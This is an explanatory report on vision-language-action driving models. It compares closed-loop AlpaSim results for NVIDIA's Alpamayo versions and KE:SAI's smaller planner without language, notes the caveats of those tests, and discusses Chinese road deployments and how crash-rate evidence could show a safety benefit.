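This is good evidence that training a model on the consequences of its own plans helps it drive better in simulation. Because training and testing both used AlpaSim, some of the gain may come from adapting to that simulator's images, controller or traffic. Testing in a different simulator would show how much of the gain remains.

The model card *alpamayo distillation* reports an outside test of Alpamayo 1.5 on 32 AlpaSim scenes. The car passed 24, caused a collision in 3 and left the road in 5. A version 35% smaller also passed 24 but caused 4 collisions. The original model passed only 20 when it ran on FlashDrive, software meant to make it faster. Each setup was run only once, so differences of a few scenes could be chance, but developers who compress or speed up a model still need to repeat the closed-loop test.

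### A much smaller planner without language

On 2 November 2026, KE:SAI reported that its camera-based planner had scored higher in AlpaSim than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. The planner has no language model and 68 million parameters, about 1/150 as many as either Alpamayo model. It trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with the 80,000 hours NVIDIA used for Alpamayo 1. Training took less than a day on one computer with eight graphics processors.

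The comparison runs the planners in the same simulator, where each planner's errors affect the rest of its drive. KE:SAI used the same trained network on all six of its benchmarks rather than tuning a separate one for AlpaSim. It has released the code, the trained network and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones, so other researchers can check the result.

But the planners differ in much more than language:

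- **Training data.** About 1,650 of KE:SAI's 1,800 hours come from NVIDIA's own public dataset, the source of AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes. Another 7 hours come from AlpaSim's training scenes. These are separate from the test scenes, but they probably resemble them more than most of NVIDIA's 80,000 hours do.
- **Route information.** KE:SAI's planner can receive exact points on the route ahead. If it used them in AlpaSim, they could have guided a drifting car back towards the road. NVIDIA added navigation guidance to Alpamayo only with version 1.5.
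- **Training method.** KE:SAI's practice of adding speed and route points late in training may account for part of the result.

The result shows that a planner can do well in these scenes without a language model and with far less computing, but removing the language model from Alpamayo might not improve it. In NVIDIA's own comparison, which tests this more directly, the version with reasoning stayed on the road more often. Outsiders can't repeat that test because NVIDIA has released Alpamayo 1's weights but not its full training data or training method.

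In its announcement, KE:SAI compares its planner only with Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. Alpamayo 2 Super had already been available for three months, and Alpamayo 2 Edge came out eight days after the announcement. Edge would be the more interesting comparison because it was trained in closed loop, while KE:SAI's planner was trained only to imitate human driving. KE:SAI also helps NVIDIA and HKU run the AlpaSim challenge, which measures how long submitted planners drive without an at-fault incident. Entries to the challenge could provide a more direct comparison if they use the same scenes and route information.

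### What is known from cars on the road

Cars with VLAs are already on sale in China. In August 2026, the trade newspaper 中国汽车报 described them as popular among new models (中国汽车报's *VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026)). It reported that supporters in the industry point to better understanding of complex scenes and to decisions that the system can explain, while critics doubt that adding language to a driving model makes it safe and reliable enough. The article gives no crash figures.

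XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, announced a new use of its VLA on 20 November 2026. According to *小鹏行业首发VLA人驾版*, a post by the car blogger 玩车小舟 (2026), the model will assist people who are driving themselves. When the driver releases the accelerator, the model assesses the surroundings and determines whether the car should coast or slow down. The post is evidence that XPeng plans to put the model in customers' cars. It describes smoother driving but gives no figures for braking errors, collisions or injuries, so it doesn't show whether the model makes the cars safer.

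NVIDIA's model card *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) calls for further testing before deployment. The published driving results for Alpamayo 2 Edge, the version meant for use in a car, come from simulation.

None of these accounts includes a measured safety outcome, such as injury crashes per million kilometres compared with human drivers on similar roads. Such a comparison requires a lot of driving. If human drivers had one injury crash per million kilometres, a system would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher.

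Crash figures alone would also reveal little about how well the model drives in a supervised car, because an attentive driver who takes over when the car drifts prevents the crash and stops the error from growing. In some cars, a separate safety system can do the same. To separate the model's driving from these corrections, a company would have to publish how often the driver or the safety system intervened and what the car would probably have done otherwise.
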